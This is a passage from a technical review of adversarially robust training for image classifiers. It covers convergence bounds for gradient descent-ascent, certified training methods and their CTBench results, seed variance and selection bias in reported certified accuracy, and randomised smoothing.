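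In the two cases where PGD training failed, Wang and colleagues tried learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10, and none brought test accuracy above 30%. Other groups have successfully trained large networks against PGD, so the failures may be specific to this setup, but no theorem guarantees that PGD training converges.

### Conditions for SGDA

For an adversary's variable that persists between steps, the usual theory assumes two things. The function f is ℓ-smooth, meaning that its gradients change by at most ℓ times the distance moved. (This ℓ is a number, unlike the loss ℓ(θ; z) above.) It also satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition in v:

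$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_v f(\theta,v)\|^2\;\ge\;\mu\,\big(\Phi(\theta)-f(\theta,v)\big)$$

This means the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its maximum, so gradient ascent can't stall at a poor local maximum. Every strongly concave function satisfies the condition, but so do some functions that are not concave, such as −v² − 3 sin² v, which curves upward in places but has only one stationary point.

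The condition number κ = ℓ/μ is the ratio of the fastest rate at which the gradient changes, ℓ, to the inner problem's weakest curvature, μ. If the inner problem has curvature 10 in one direction and 1 in another, κ is 10. A step size that is safe for the sharp direction then removes only a tenth of the error in the flat direction per step.

SGDA uses noisy gradients g_θ and g_v, and takes larger steps on v than on θ by a factor R:

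$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{R}\,g_\theta,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+\eta\,g_v$$

Why v has to move faster is visible in a small example with κ = 10:

$$f(\theta,v)=-\tfrac12\theta^2+\theta v-0.05v^2$$

The best v for a given θ is 10θ, which makes the worst-case loss Φ(θ) = 4.5θ², with its minimum at zero. But if v lags behind 10θ, the term −½θ² dominates and pushes θ away from zero. For small steps, SGDA with exact gradients spirals into the minimum if R is above 10 and outwards if R is below 10.

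### The cost of SGDA

Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, settled how many steps SGDA needs under these conditions. Up to constant factors, the number is

$$\frac{\kappa^2\ell\Delta}{\tau^2}+\frac{\kappa^4\ell\Delta\sigma^2}{\tau^4}$$

where σ² is the variance of the gradients and Δ limits how far the starting loss lies above the minimum. Yang and colleagues had already proved that SGDA needs no more than this if it updates θ and v in turn, and Ha proved the same for simultaneous updates. Ha's main contribution is the lower bound. For any fixed R and any step sizes that never increase, some problem requires this many steps.

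The powers κ² and κ⁴ both arise because the gradient for the weights is wrong when v is not at its maximum. The error is at most κ times the remaining gradient in v. Squaring this error gives κ², and in Ha's proof the ascent on v has to be faster by about that factor to compensate. The larger steps on v add noise in proportion to the square of the step size, which produces κ⁴.

Ha also showed that a ratio R of order κ² is necessary in general. In the example above, R only had to exceed κ, but that inner problem is strongly concave. Under the PL condition alone, Ha constructed a problem with two weights and five adversary variables in which SGDA with a much smaller R circles forever, even with exact gradients. The worst-case loss is again bowl-shaped, so minimising it would be trivial if v tracked the inner maximum as the weights changed.

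Too large an R is also harmful, because the weights then move slowly and errors caused in them by noise in v last longer. The upper bound for simultaneous updates uses R = 16κ², which is 1,600 when κ = 10. If ℓ = 1 as well, the proof allows steps of at most about 0.00008 on the weights and 0.125 on v.

The noise term usually dominates. With ℓ, Δ and σ all equal to 1, κ = 10 and τ = 0.1, the first term in the formula is 10,000 and the noise term is 100 million. Halving τ multiplies the first term by 4 and the noise term by 16, for a total of about 1.6 billion.

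Larger batches reduce the number of steps but not the total work, since a batch of b examples divides σ² by b:

| Batch size | Steps | Gradients computed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 100 million |
| 100 | 1 million | 101 million |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 200 million |
| 100,000 | 11,000 | 1.1 billion |

Up to a batch size of about 10,000, larger batches reduce the number of steps and add almost no time per step on hardware that processes a batch in parallel. Beyond that, most of the additional gradients are wasted. All of this assumes unbiased gradients, so it does not apply directly when the training algorithm solves the worst-case reweighting separately on each mini-batch.

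Ha's lower bound covers only a fixed ratio and step sizes that are set in advance and never increase. Neural network training often begins with a warm-up that increases the step size, and Ha notes that the result does not rule out faster convergence with such schedules.

### Smoothed and momentum methods

Yang and colleagues analysed smoothed alternating gradient descent-ascent, which adds a penalty for moving the weights away from an anchor point that slowly follows them. This steadies the descent, so v lags less. The number of steps drops to order κ/τ² + κ²σ²/τ⁴. Ha cites an August 2026 lower bound by Siyu Pan and Jiajin Li showing that no method using only gradients can improve on κ/τ² when the gradients are exact. It is still open whether κ² is the best possible with noisy gradients.

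Momentum methods average gradients over recent steps to reduce noise. Ha lists one that takes on the order of (κ³σ + κ⁴σ³)/τ³ gradients. It makes the stronger assumption that the gradient of each individual sample is smooth, not just their average. When the training set has a finite number n of examples, variance reduction can also correct the noise with occasional passes over many examples. One such method, SPIDER-GDA, takes about n + √n κ²/τ² gradients.

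The table applies these formulas with κ = 10, n = 50,000 and the other constants equal to 1.

| Method | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGDA | 100 million | 1.6 billion | 1 trillion |
| Smoothed | 1 million | 16 million | 10 billion |
| Momentum | 11 million | 88 million | 11 billion |
| Variance reduction | 2.3 million | 9 million | 224 million |

The formulas omit constants and some logarithms, so the columns show how the work grows, not which method would need the least work at a given τ. The growth rates favour variance reduction and momentum at small τ, and smoothing improves on SGDA at every τ. The advantage in practice is less certain. Yang and colleagues tested smoothing on generative adversarial networks, which learn to imitate data, and on robust regression, but not on image classifiers under attack.

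If the inner problem is concave but not strongly concave, SGDA becomes much slower. Gao and Liu (2025) review earlier results in *Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex Minimax Problems* and report that this case takes on the order of 1/τ⁸ gradients, so halving τ takes 256 times as many. This rate applies to a neural network trained with running probabilities for examples or groups, because the loss is linear in those probabilities. A chi-square penalty on the probabilities makes the inner problem strongly concave and restores the faster rates, much as the Wasserstein penalty does for inputs.

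### Guarantees for a single run

Most of these results bound an average over many hypothetical training runs and over all the steps within each run. Yang and colleagues' algorithm, for instance, returns the weights from a randomly chosen step. But a developer usually trains once and keeps the last or best checkpoint.

Markov's inequality turns a bound on an average into a statement about one run, but it requires many more steps. Keeping the failure probability at or below q means multiplying the target for the average squared gradient by q. When the number of steps grows as 1/τ⁴, this increases it by a factor of 1/q², which is 10,000 for a failure probability of 1%.

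Direct proofs give much better bounds. *High-probability complexity bounds for stochastic non-convex minimax optimization* (Laguel, Syed and colleagues, 2024) studies the smoothed method with light-tailed noise, which rarely produces very large errors. Gao and Liu's review gives the paper's rate as 1/τ⁴ + log(1/q)/τ², leaving out κ and other factors. At τ = 0.1, lowering the failure probability from 1% to one in a million increases this expression by only about 9%.

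*High Probability Convergence Guarantees of Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent* (Ha, 2026) gave the first such guarantees for SGDA itself. With light-tailed noise, these guarantees match the best known rates for convergence on average. With heavy-tailed noise, where very large errors are more common, Ha proved that SGDA has no such guarantee in general. Clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, restores the guarantee. This requirement is easy to meet because many people already clip gradients when training neural networks.

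The theorems also assume step sizes set using ℓ and κ, which nobody knows for a large network. Gao and Liu describe a method that estimates ℓ during training by trying a value and revising it if progress falls short.

### Weaker smoothness assumptions

Some functions, such as θ⁴, have no finite ℓ. The curvature of θ⁴ is 12θ², which grows without limit but more slowly than the gradient, 4θ³. The function therefore meets a weaker condition that allows more curvature where the gradient is larger.

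Gao and Liu (2026), in *An Efficient Stochastic First-Order Algorithm for Nonconvex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization*, handle this case by averaging recent gradients for the weights and using only the direction of the average, so every weight update has the same length. They update the adversary's variable with ordinary ascent steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method reaches the target within about log(1/(τδ))/τ⁴ gradients, using batches of constant size. An earlier method needed 1/(δ⁴τ⁴) gradients, where the factor 1/δ⁴ is 100 million at δ = 0.01. It also needed batches that grow as 1/τ².

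The improvement holds only if the inner problem is strongly concave, the noise in the weights' gradient has a fixed limit, and v starts close to its maximum. Gao and Liu tested the method on a distributionally robust problem, which is closer to reweighting examples than to attacking pixels.

ReLU networks pose a different difficulty because their gradients jump wherever a unit switches on or off. Earlier theory for non-smooth problems required weak convexity, meaning that adding a large enough parabola makes the function convex. Shi and Luo (2026), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, point out that ReLU networks may not satisfy this condition. For example, −ReLU(θ) has a downward kink at zero, which adding a parabola cannot remove because parabolas are smooth.

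Without weak convexity, even finding a point with a nearly zero generalised gradient is intractable. Shi and Luo use a weaker condition, Goldstein stationarity, which requires only that some average of the gradients within a small distance of the point be nearly zero. For example, |θ| has gradient 1 at θ = 0.01, so that point is not stationary in the usual sense. But the gradients within 0.02 of it include both 1 and −1, which average to zero, so it is Goldstein stationary.

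Their algorithms reach such points using only loss values, not gradients, but the number of evaluations depends heavily on the number of variables. One bound for a strongly concave inner problem contains the cube of the number of variables, which is about 10¹⁶ for MixTrain's small CIFAR-10 network with 214,918 weights. The result proves that convergence is possible in principle but does not explain why ordinary training works.

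### Whether the assumptions hold for image attacks

Shi and Luo drop the smoothness assumption but still need a loss that is concave in v. The loss of a ReLU network is generally not concave in the pixels. In Soltanalian's Max-Cut construction, which gives hard instances of the inner problem, the output is even convex in each input, nearly the opposite of what the theory requires.

The PL condition is weaker, but it also fails. For the function ReLU(x − 1), the gradient at x = 0 is zero even though the function is larger for x > 1. An attack that starts in such a flat region never moves. The PL condition implies that all local maxima around an image have the same loss, but experiments with trained networks contradict this. Mądry and colleagues found many distinct local maxima around each image, and Wang and colleagues later found inputs with much larger losses that PGD had missed.

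Yang and colleagues cite work showing that the PL condition holds for very large neural networks, but that work treats the loss as a function of the weights. Robust training needs the condition to hold for the loss as a function of the adversary's variable. That may be a reasonable assumption when the adversary is itself a large network, as in generative adversarial networks, but an adversary who changes pixels controls the input, not the weights.

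Another mismatch is that Ha's analysis lets v take any value, while a pixel attack has to stop at the edge of the box around the image, where the gradient is usually not zero.

None of these theorems covers PGD training of a ReLU network on images. Convergence is best supported for smooth networks trained against a weak adversary, where Sinha and colleagues' theorem applies, and for adversaries that reweight the data, where the inner problem is concave by construction.

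### Why a small gradient certifies no input

Even when all the assumptions hold, convergence guarantees only that the gradient of an average loss is small. For example, the gradient is zero for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and ten equally common classes when all its weights and biases are zero. This network outputs ten zeros for every image, so it classifies no better than chance. Its loss is log 10, or about 2.3, under any perturbation.

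This network is nevertheless an exact stationary point of the worst-case loss. Changing only one layer has no effect, because the first layer outputs only zeros and the second multiplies its input by zero. The final offsets are already the best constant outputs for equally common classes. Training is unlikely to end there, but the theorems do not exclude it.

Gradients from different images can also cancel. If raising a weight would reduce one image's worst-case loss and increase another's at the same rate, their gradients for that weight average to zero, even though both images may remain vulnerable.

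A low average loss would be better evidence than a small gradient, but like a marginal guarantee, it does not cover any single input.

Robustness certificates do not require training to converge. Sinha and colleagues' bound holds for all weights at once, including those from a run that stopped early, and a verifier can check any set of weights.

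## Exact certificates after approximate training

A training run can sample its images, bounds and attacks, stop before it converges, and still produce a network with exact certificates. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The claim to prove is that a network with weights θ gives the label y to every input in the perturbation set around x. The claim does not mention how anyone found θ.
2. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set, using rules that are valid for any weights.
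3. The network in use computes the same function that the verifier analysed.
4. The verifier's arithmetic is correct.

If the bound is positive, the claim is true, regardless of sampling error in training. That error changes θ, so it can turn a positive bound into a negative one.

The linear classifier with weights (2, −1) has a worst margin of 0.9 at the input (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.2, so the input gets a certificate. Suppose noisy training had ended at the weights (1, −1.5) instead. The classifier would still classify the input correctly, with a margin of 0.25, but the worst perturbation would reduce the margin by 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. The worst margin would then be −0.25, so the verifier would issue no certificate.

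### Sampling verifiers, random networks and rounding

A verifier that draws random samples gives a weaker guarantee. For instance, the bound from random projections can be too high by chance. Testing random inputs from the box has the same weakness. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training, uses 50 random inputs per image to count the ReLUs that switch between active and inactive. Any error makes the count too low, because a ReLU may switch at an input outside the sample. The count is good enough for describing a network, but a proof has to cover every input in the box.

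Even a sound verifier's certificate may not cover every run of a network that behaves randomly. The two-unit network from earlier sections has the score h₁ − h₂, with a true minimum of 0.9. Suppose it switched off each hidden unit at random every time it ran. The certificate would then apply only when both units were on. With h₁ off, the score is −h₂, which is never positive, so the network could not give the right answer. One could verify all four combinations of units, but 1,000 such units would have 2^1000. Randomised smoothing instead handles random noise with certificates that hold with high probability.

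Batch normalisation can cause a similar mismatch. During training, it rescales a layer's values using the mean and spread of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. Mao and colleagues use fixed statistics for testing, which makes the network a deterministic function. A certificate for that function would not cover a deployed network that still used batch statistics.

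Rounding can make a certificate false. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so subtracting 1 from 100,000,000 changes nothing. The sum 100,000,000 − 1 − 100,000,000 + 0.5 therefore comes out as 0.5 instead of −0.5. A verifier that made this error when computing a margin would certify an input that the network misclassifies.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reviews evidence that such errors do occur. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 how to find counterexamples to false robustness claims. In a 2025 benchmark aimed at floating-point errors, 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong, though the rate on ordinary networks may well be lower. The organisers of the 2025 verification competition also found that the same verification can give different results on different hardware.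 A verifier can guard against these errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which makes it slower and its bounds slightly looser.

None of these problems comes from sampling during training. A network trained on the exact worst-case loss would have them too.

### Small boxes around an attack point

Since the verifier checks the trained network without relying on the training loss, that loss doesn't have to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Most newer methods minimise a loss between the attack loss and the certified loss, and they usually produce better networks than methods that minimise an upper bound.

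SABR, which Mark Müller and colleagues introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), computes interval bounds for only a small part of the perturbation set:

1. Run a PGD attack in the full box of radius ε.
2. Place a smaller box of radius λε as close to the attack point as possible without leaving the full box.
3. Pass the small box through the network with interval bounds, and compute the loss at the worst outputs they allow.

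With λ = 0 this is adversarial training, and with λ = 1 it is interval training. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues use λ = 0.1. The small box is then a tenth as wide as the full box in each of 3,072 dimensions, so it has 10^−3072 of the full box's volume.

In the two-unit network, interval bounds over the full box give a lowest score of 0.3, while the true minimum is 0.9. With λ = 0.1, the small box has radius 0.02. If the attack finds the worst corner, (0.8, 0.7), the small box is centred at (0.82, 0.68). In this box, the first unit is at least 0.9 and the second is always inactive, so the bound equals the true minimum of 0.9.

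But the corner (0.8, 0.3) is a local minimum with a score of 1.1, and a gradient attack that starts near it will stop there. The small box around that corner gives a lowest score of 1.26 − 0.24 = 1.02, which is not a valid lower bound because the true minimum is 0.9. SABR's loss would then be lower than the worst-case loss, and a verifier that relied on it could issue false certificates. Using it only as a training loss does not create this risk.

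### Combining attacks and interval bounds

TAPS splits the network into two parts. It propagates the full input box through the first part with interval bounds, then runs a PGD attack on the second part within the resulting box of hidden values. The interval bounds raise the loss estimate because the hidden box includes values that no allowed input can produce. This partly cancels the error from the attack, which may miss the worst hidden value and so underestimate the loss. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's smaller input box.

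MTL-IBP is simpler. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, take a weighted average of the two losses:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{certified}}$$

In the two-unit network, suppose the attack stops at the local minimum, where the logistic loss is 0.29. The true worst-case loss is 0.34, and the certified loss from interval bounds is 0.55. The mixture underestimates the worst-case loss at α = 0.01, where it is 0.29, and overestimates it at α = 0.5, where it is 0.42. The two are equal at about α = 0.2, but nobody could find that value on a real network without knowing the worst-case loss.

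De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if changing one parameter moves it continuously from the attack loss to the certified loss, as with SABR and MTL-IBP. They argue that this flexibility matters more than the particular formula. When they tuned SABR carefully, it did about as well as their own losses.

Mao and colleagues found that MTL-IBP works best when the attack in its loss takes a single step, except on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and that more steps lower certified accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 exception, the attack also searches a box twice as wide as the perturbation set, so even the attack loss is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

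### The CTBench comparison

Earlier papers often copied results for competing methods from publications that used different verifiers and time limits. Mao and colleagues put the methods into one library, retuned them and trained the same seven-layer network with each. They then verified every network by branch and bound, which splits ReLUs into cases as Reluplex does but only computes bounds on the network's output in each case. The search stops when it has proved every case safe, found a counterexample or run for 1,000 seconds on the image.

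| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: ordinary | CIFAR-10, 2/255: certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: ordinary | CIFAR-10, 8/255: certified | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: ordinary | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% | 26.8% | 19.8% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% | 57.1% | 48.3% | 32.6% | 28.4% | 22.1% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% | 30.6% | 21.0% |
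| TAPS | 74.4% | 61.3% | 50.0% | 35.3% | 28.6% | 21.6% |
| STAPS | 77.1% | 64.2% | 51.5% | 35.1% | 30.6% | 22.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% | 36.0% | 27.7% |

Unsound losses clearly outperform interval training at small perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP improves certified accuracy by 8 points and ordinary accuracy by 11 points over interval training. At 8/255 it has almost no advantage in certified accuracy, though its ordinary accuracy is still 6 points higher.

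Some of the progress that earlier papers reported came from weak baselines. Better tuning and a corrected treatment of batch normalisation raised interval training's result on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from a published 52.9% to 56.0%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, interval training now trails the best newer method by 0.15 points instead of 0.52.

Mao and colleagues also report a certified accuracy of about zero for PGD-trained networks, but they estimated this from the first ten test images, none of which they could verify in time. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. On Tiny ImageNet, De Palma later certified 17.4% of the first 500 images for a different PGD-trained network. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 1.2% at 2/255 and zero at 8/255, which supports the estimate of about zero for that dataset.

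The choice of verifier can matter more than the choice of training method. Mao and colleagues applied three verifiers to the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255:

| Training method | Certified by interval bounds | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by branch and bound | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| SABR | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% | 65.6% |
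| STAPS | 0.7% | 30.9% | 64.2% | 66.1% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

MTL-IBP uses interval bounds in its loss, but those bounds certify almost none of the images on the network it trains. Branch and bound certifies nearly two thirds of the images on the same network, and all of those certificates are exact. Verification took about 75 hours, compared with about 10 for training. For another 3.3% of the images, the attack found no counterexample and the verifier found no proof.

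### Why tighter or sounder losses can train worse networks

Training with interval bounds often produces better networks than training with tighter bounds. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this partly to jumps in the tighter bounds as the weights change.

A CROWN bound can jump when the weights change only slightly. CROWN bounds an ambiguous ReLU from below by its input z if the upper limit of z is further from zero than the lower limit, and by 0 otherwise. If z ranges from −0.61 to 0.60, CROWN uses 0, so the lower bound on the output is 0. If a tiny change in the weights moves the range to −0.60 to 0.61, CROWN uses z, and the lower bound drops to −0.60. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. Interval bounds give 0 in both cases and change continuously with the weights.

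This tendency does not always hold. CROWN-IBP is tighter than plain intervals and did better in two of the three settings in the CTBench comparison, but it did 2.7 points worse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

A sound interval loss has a different drawback. It constrains the weights too much, because a low certified loss requires weights that keep the intervals narrow, and few accurate networks have such weights. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures this by tightness, roughly the width of the best possible bounds divided by the width of the interval bounds. Tightness depended mainly on the size of the box propagated during training, and high tightness was generally unnecessary for robustness. This helps explain why SABR's small boxes work. A little tightness still seems to help, since two other certified training methods produced networks far less tight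 than SABR's but about ten times tighter than PGD's.

In the CTBench comparison, the networks with the lowest tightness had the highest certified accuracy at small ε. At large ε this pattern no longer held, and networks of similar tightness could differ a lot in certified accuracy.

De Palma and colleagues tested whether a more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss trains a better network. They trained networks on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, using three losses and five values of the mixing parameter for each. They then approximated the worst-case loss on 100 of the remaining images by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per rival class. The network with the lowest sum of ordinary and worst-case losses was often not the one whose training loss was most accurate. Training losses that overestimated the worst-case loss did better at a perturbation radius of 2/255, and those that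 underestimated it did better at 8/255.

The result at 2/255 is more convincing because the branch-and-bound loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so a training loss above it must also be above the true worst case. A training loss below it, as at 8/255, might be close to the true worst-case loss.

### Learning from robust teachers

PGD-trained networks are more accurate than certified ones but very hard to verify. Two methods from 2026 use a PGD-trained network to teach a student network that also trains on interval bounds.

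De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to reproduce the teacher's activations just before the last layer. It adds this to CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that mixes the scores instead of the losses. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, compares class probabilities instead:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{certified}}$$

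The KL divergence is zero when the student's probabilities at the attacked input x_adv match the teacher's at the unaltered input x. The KL term is not a bound of any kind. If the teacher gives the true class 60% in a two-class problem and the student gives it 99%, the KL term is about 1.2, although the student's ordinary loss is only 0.01. If the teacher is wrong and the student copies it exactly, the KL term is zero even though the student is also wrong.

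The table compares both methods with MTL-IBP and with SortNet, a 2022 network whose architecture limits how much its outputs can change when its input changes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: ordinary | CIFAR-10, 2/255: certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: ordinary | CIFAR-10, 8/255: certified | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: ordinary | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 35.97% | 27.73% |
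| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% | 43.78% | 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% | 25.69% | 18.18% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of any ReLU network in all three settings, by less than half a point. CC-Dist's gain in ordinary accuracy is larger, nearly 8 points over MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet. SortNet still leads by a wide margin at 8/255. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and ε = 1/255, CC-Dist reached 14.0% certified accuracy.

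The teacher's robustness matters even though almost none of it can be proved. When De Palma used a teacher with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the student's certified accuracy was lower than that of CC-IBP without a teacher.

Melis and colleagues report a much larger lead for AD-CERT over CC-Dist, up to 5.4 points, when they trained both methods with the same teacher and settings. But they chose those settings for AD-CERT. Their version of CC-Dist reached 59.8% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while De Palma's own version reached 64.6%. They acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the difference, and 0.5 points is probably a fairer estimate of the lead.

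### How much the random seed matters

A lead of half a point could be due to chance, because training depends on a random seed. The seed sets things like the starting weights and the order of the images, so training with a different seed gives a different network.

Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, changing only the random seed. They stopped each run when test accuracy reached 99.4%, then tried to certify the first 100 test images with α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, allowing five minutes per attempt. They repeated the experiment on images of the surface of Mars, in which the network has to detect frost.

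| Dataset | ε | Mean certified accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The best and worst MNIST networks were as much as 83 points apart, although the standard deviation of their ordinary accuracy was 0.06 points. Le and Cao compare this spread with the improvements of 2 to 10 points that eleven papers report without confidence intervals, and conclude that such results are unconvincing.

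That goes too far, because their networks had only ordinary training, while most work on certified accuracy trains for robustness. They also measured at radii where certified accuracy falls steeply. The mean drops by 59 points between ε = 0.006 and 0.008, so a spread of 29 points amounts to only about 0.001 in the perturbation a network can withstand.

Certified training results vary far less between seeds at the ε used in training. Over three seeds, Mao and colleagues found standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.7 points. Even this variation matters when comparing the newest results. If each method's standard deviation is 0.4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2, or about 0.57 points, so a lead of less than 1.1 points could easily be chance. All the differences in certified accuracy between MTL-IBP, CC-Dist and AD-CERT in the table above are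 below 1.1 points.

Repeated runs make the comparison clearer. De Palma trained six networks with each method. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy averaged 64.43% ± 0.24 with the teacher and 63.51% ± 0.25 without it (95% intervals), so the gain is real. At 8/255, the averages were 35.05% ± 0.50 with the teacher and 34.89% ± 0.39 without it, so there was no clear gain. Melis and colleagues ran three seeds at 8/255 and found 35.78% ± 0.15 for AD-CERT and 35.05% ± 0.90 for MTL-IBP.

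Exact certificates do not carry over to a retrained network, even if the code and data are unchanged, so a developer who retrains has to verify again.

### One certified input and a test-set average

A certified accuracy of 50% on 1,000 test images means that 500 images have proofs. For those images nothing is uncertain, but as a prediction for new images, 50% is only an estimate. If the test images are a random sample, the 95% interval for n images with a certified share p is about

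$$p\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.5, the 95% margin of error is ±9.8 percentage points on the 100 images that Le and Cao used, ±3.1 on 1,000 images, and ±1.0 on 10,000.

Chance probably explains much of the spread in their frost results at ε = 0.0006. If ten networks were equally robust but passed on different images by chance, a sample of 100 images would produce a spread of up to about 5 points, close to the 5.9 they measured. When they split the 100 images into halves, the correlation between the networks' scores on the two halves was only 31%. On MNIST the correlation was at least 96.6%, so those networks really did differ.

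The formula fails if the images are not a random sample. To save time, De Palma compared teachers and students on the first 500 images of each test set. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student's certified accuracy was 64.4% on those images and 64.6% on the full set. On the reduced ImageNet, it was 5.6% on the first 500 and 14.0% on the full set, a gap more than twice the 95% margin of error. The images may be sorted by class, in which case the first 500 would cover only a few of the 1,000 classes.

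The results of two networks tested on the same images can't be treated as independent, because many images are easy or hard for both. For six training methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues counted how many of the six networks passed each image. All six passed 4,311 images and none passed 2,350. The full counts imply that two of these networks disagree on about 1,500 images on average. The 95% margin for the difference between them is therefore 1.96 × √1,500 ≈ 76 images, or 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if the results were treated as independent. Neither margin includes the variation between seeds.

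Measuring certified accuracy also requires true labels, which a deployed system doesn't have. For a new image, the verifier can prove that the network gives the same answer throughout the perturbation set, but that answer may be wrong.

### Choosing the best of several runs

Choosing the network with the highest certified accuracy on a test set makes the reported figure too high, because the highest score tends to be partly due to luck. Suppose ten networks each have a true certified accuracy of 50%, and their test errors are independent. The highest of their ten scores will on average be 2.4 percentage points above 50% with 1,000 test images, and 0.8 points above with 10,000. Real networks share many of their errors, so the bias is usually smaller. Choosing a network this way doesn't affect the certificates themselves, since the verifier has proved each one for that network.

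This kind of selection is normal in the field. De Palma and colleagues write that they tuned directly on the evaluation sets, as seems to be standard practice, and De Palma did the same in 2026. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues tried four teachers, got certified accuracies of 35.21%, 35.60%, 35.61% and 35.84%, and reported the highest in their main comparison. The bias there seems tiny, because the average over three seeds was 35.78%.

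It is fine to deploy the most robust of ten networks as long as the reported accuracy comes from images not used to choose it. Le and Cao object to choosing the best seed at all, since it treats the seed as a setting to tune. With the CIFAR-10 test set, one could choose on 5,000 images and report on the other 5,000. This would remove the selection bias but widen the 95% interval from ±1.0 to ±1.4 percentage points.

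## Training and certifying with random noise samples

An exact certificate requires a verifier to bound every layer of the network, which becomes impractical for large networks. Randomised smoothing instead treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. The certificate depends only on how often that class comes up, so the method works for networks of any size. Because this frequency is estimated from random samples, the certificate holds only with high probability.

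### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, the base classifier, and define a smoothed classifier

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

The noise η is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class. Then g gives the same answer at every input within a Euclidean distance of

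$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A class that wins 90% of the votes gives a radius of 1.28σ, and 99% gives 2.33σ. At 50% the radius is zero.

The perturbation set is now a Euclidean ball instead of a box. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 1 allows an adversary to change one pixel value by its full range, or 1,000 pixel values by 8/255 each.

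To see why the formula holds, suppose an adversary moves the input by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the winning class loses votes. We know only that this class covers a region containing a share p_A of the original cloud. In the worst case, the region contains as little as possible of the shifted cloud. It therefore consists of the points where the shifted cloud is thinnest relative to the original one. For normal noise, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The share of the shifted cloud in that region is

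$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$$

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The formula is exact for linear classifiers because the worst case is a linear classifier. The earlier classifier with weights (2, −1) has a score of 1.5 at the input (1, 0.5), so the boundary is 1.5/√5 = 0.67 away. With σ = 0.5, each noisy copy falls on the correct side with probability Φ(1.34) = 0.91, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.34 = 0.67. For other classifiers, the true radius can be much larger than the certified one. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, although the formula certifies only an arbitrarily small radius at one input.

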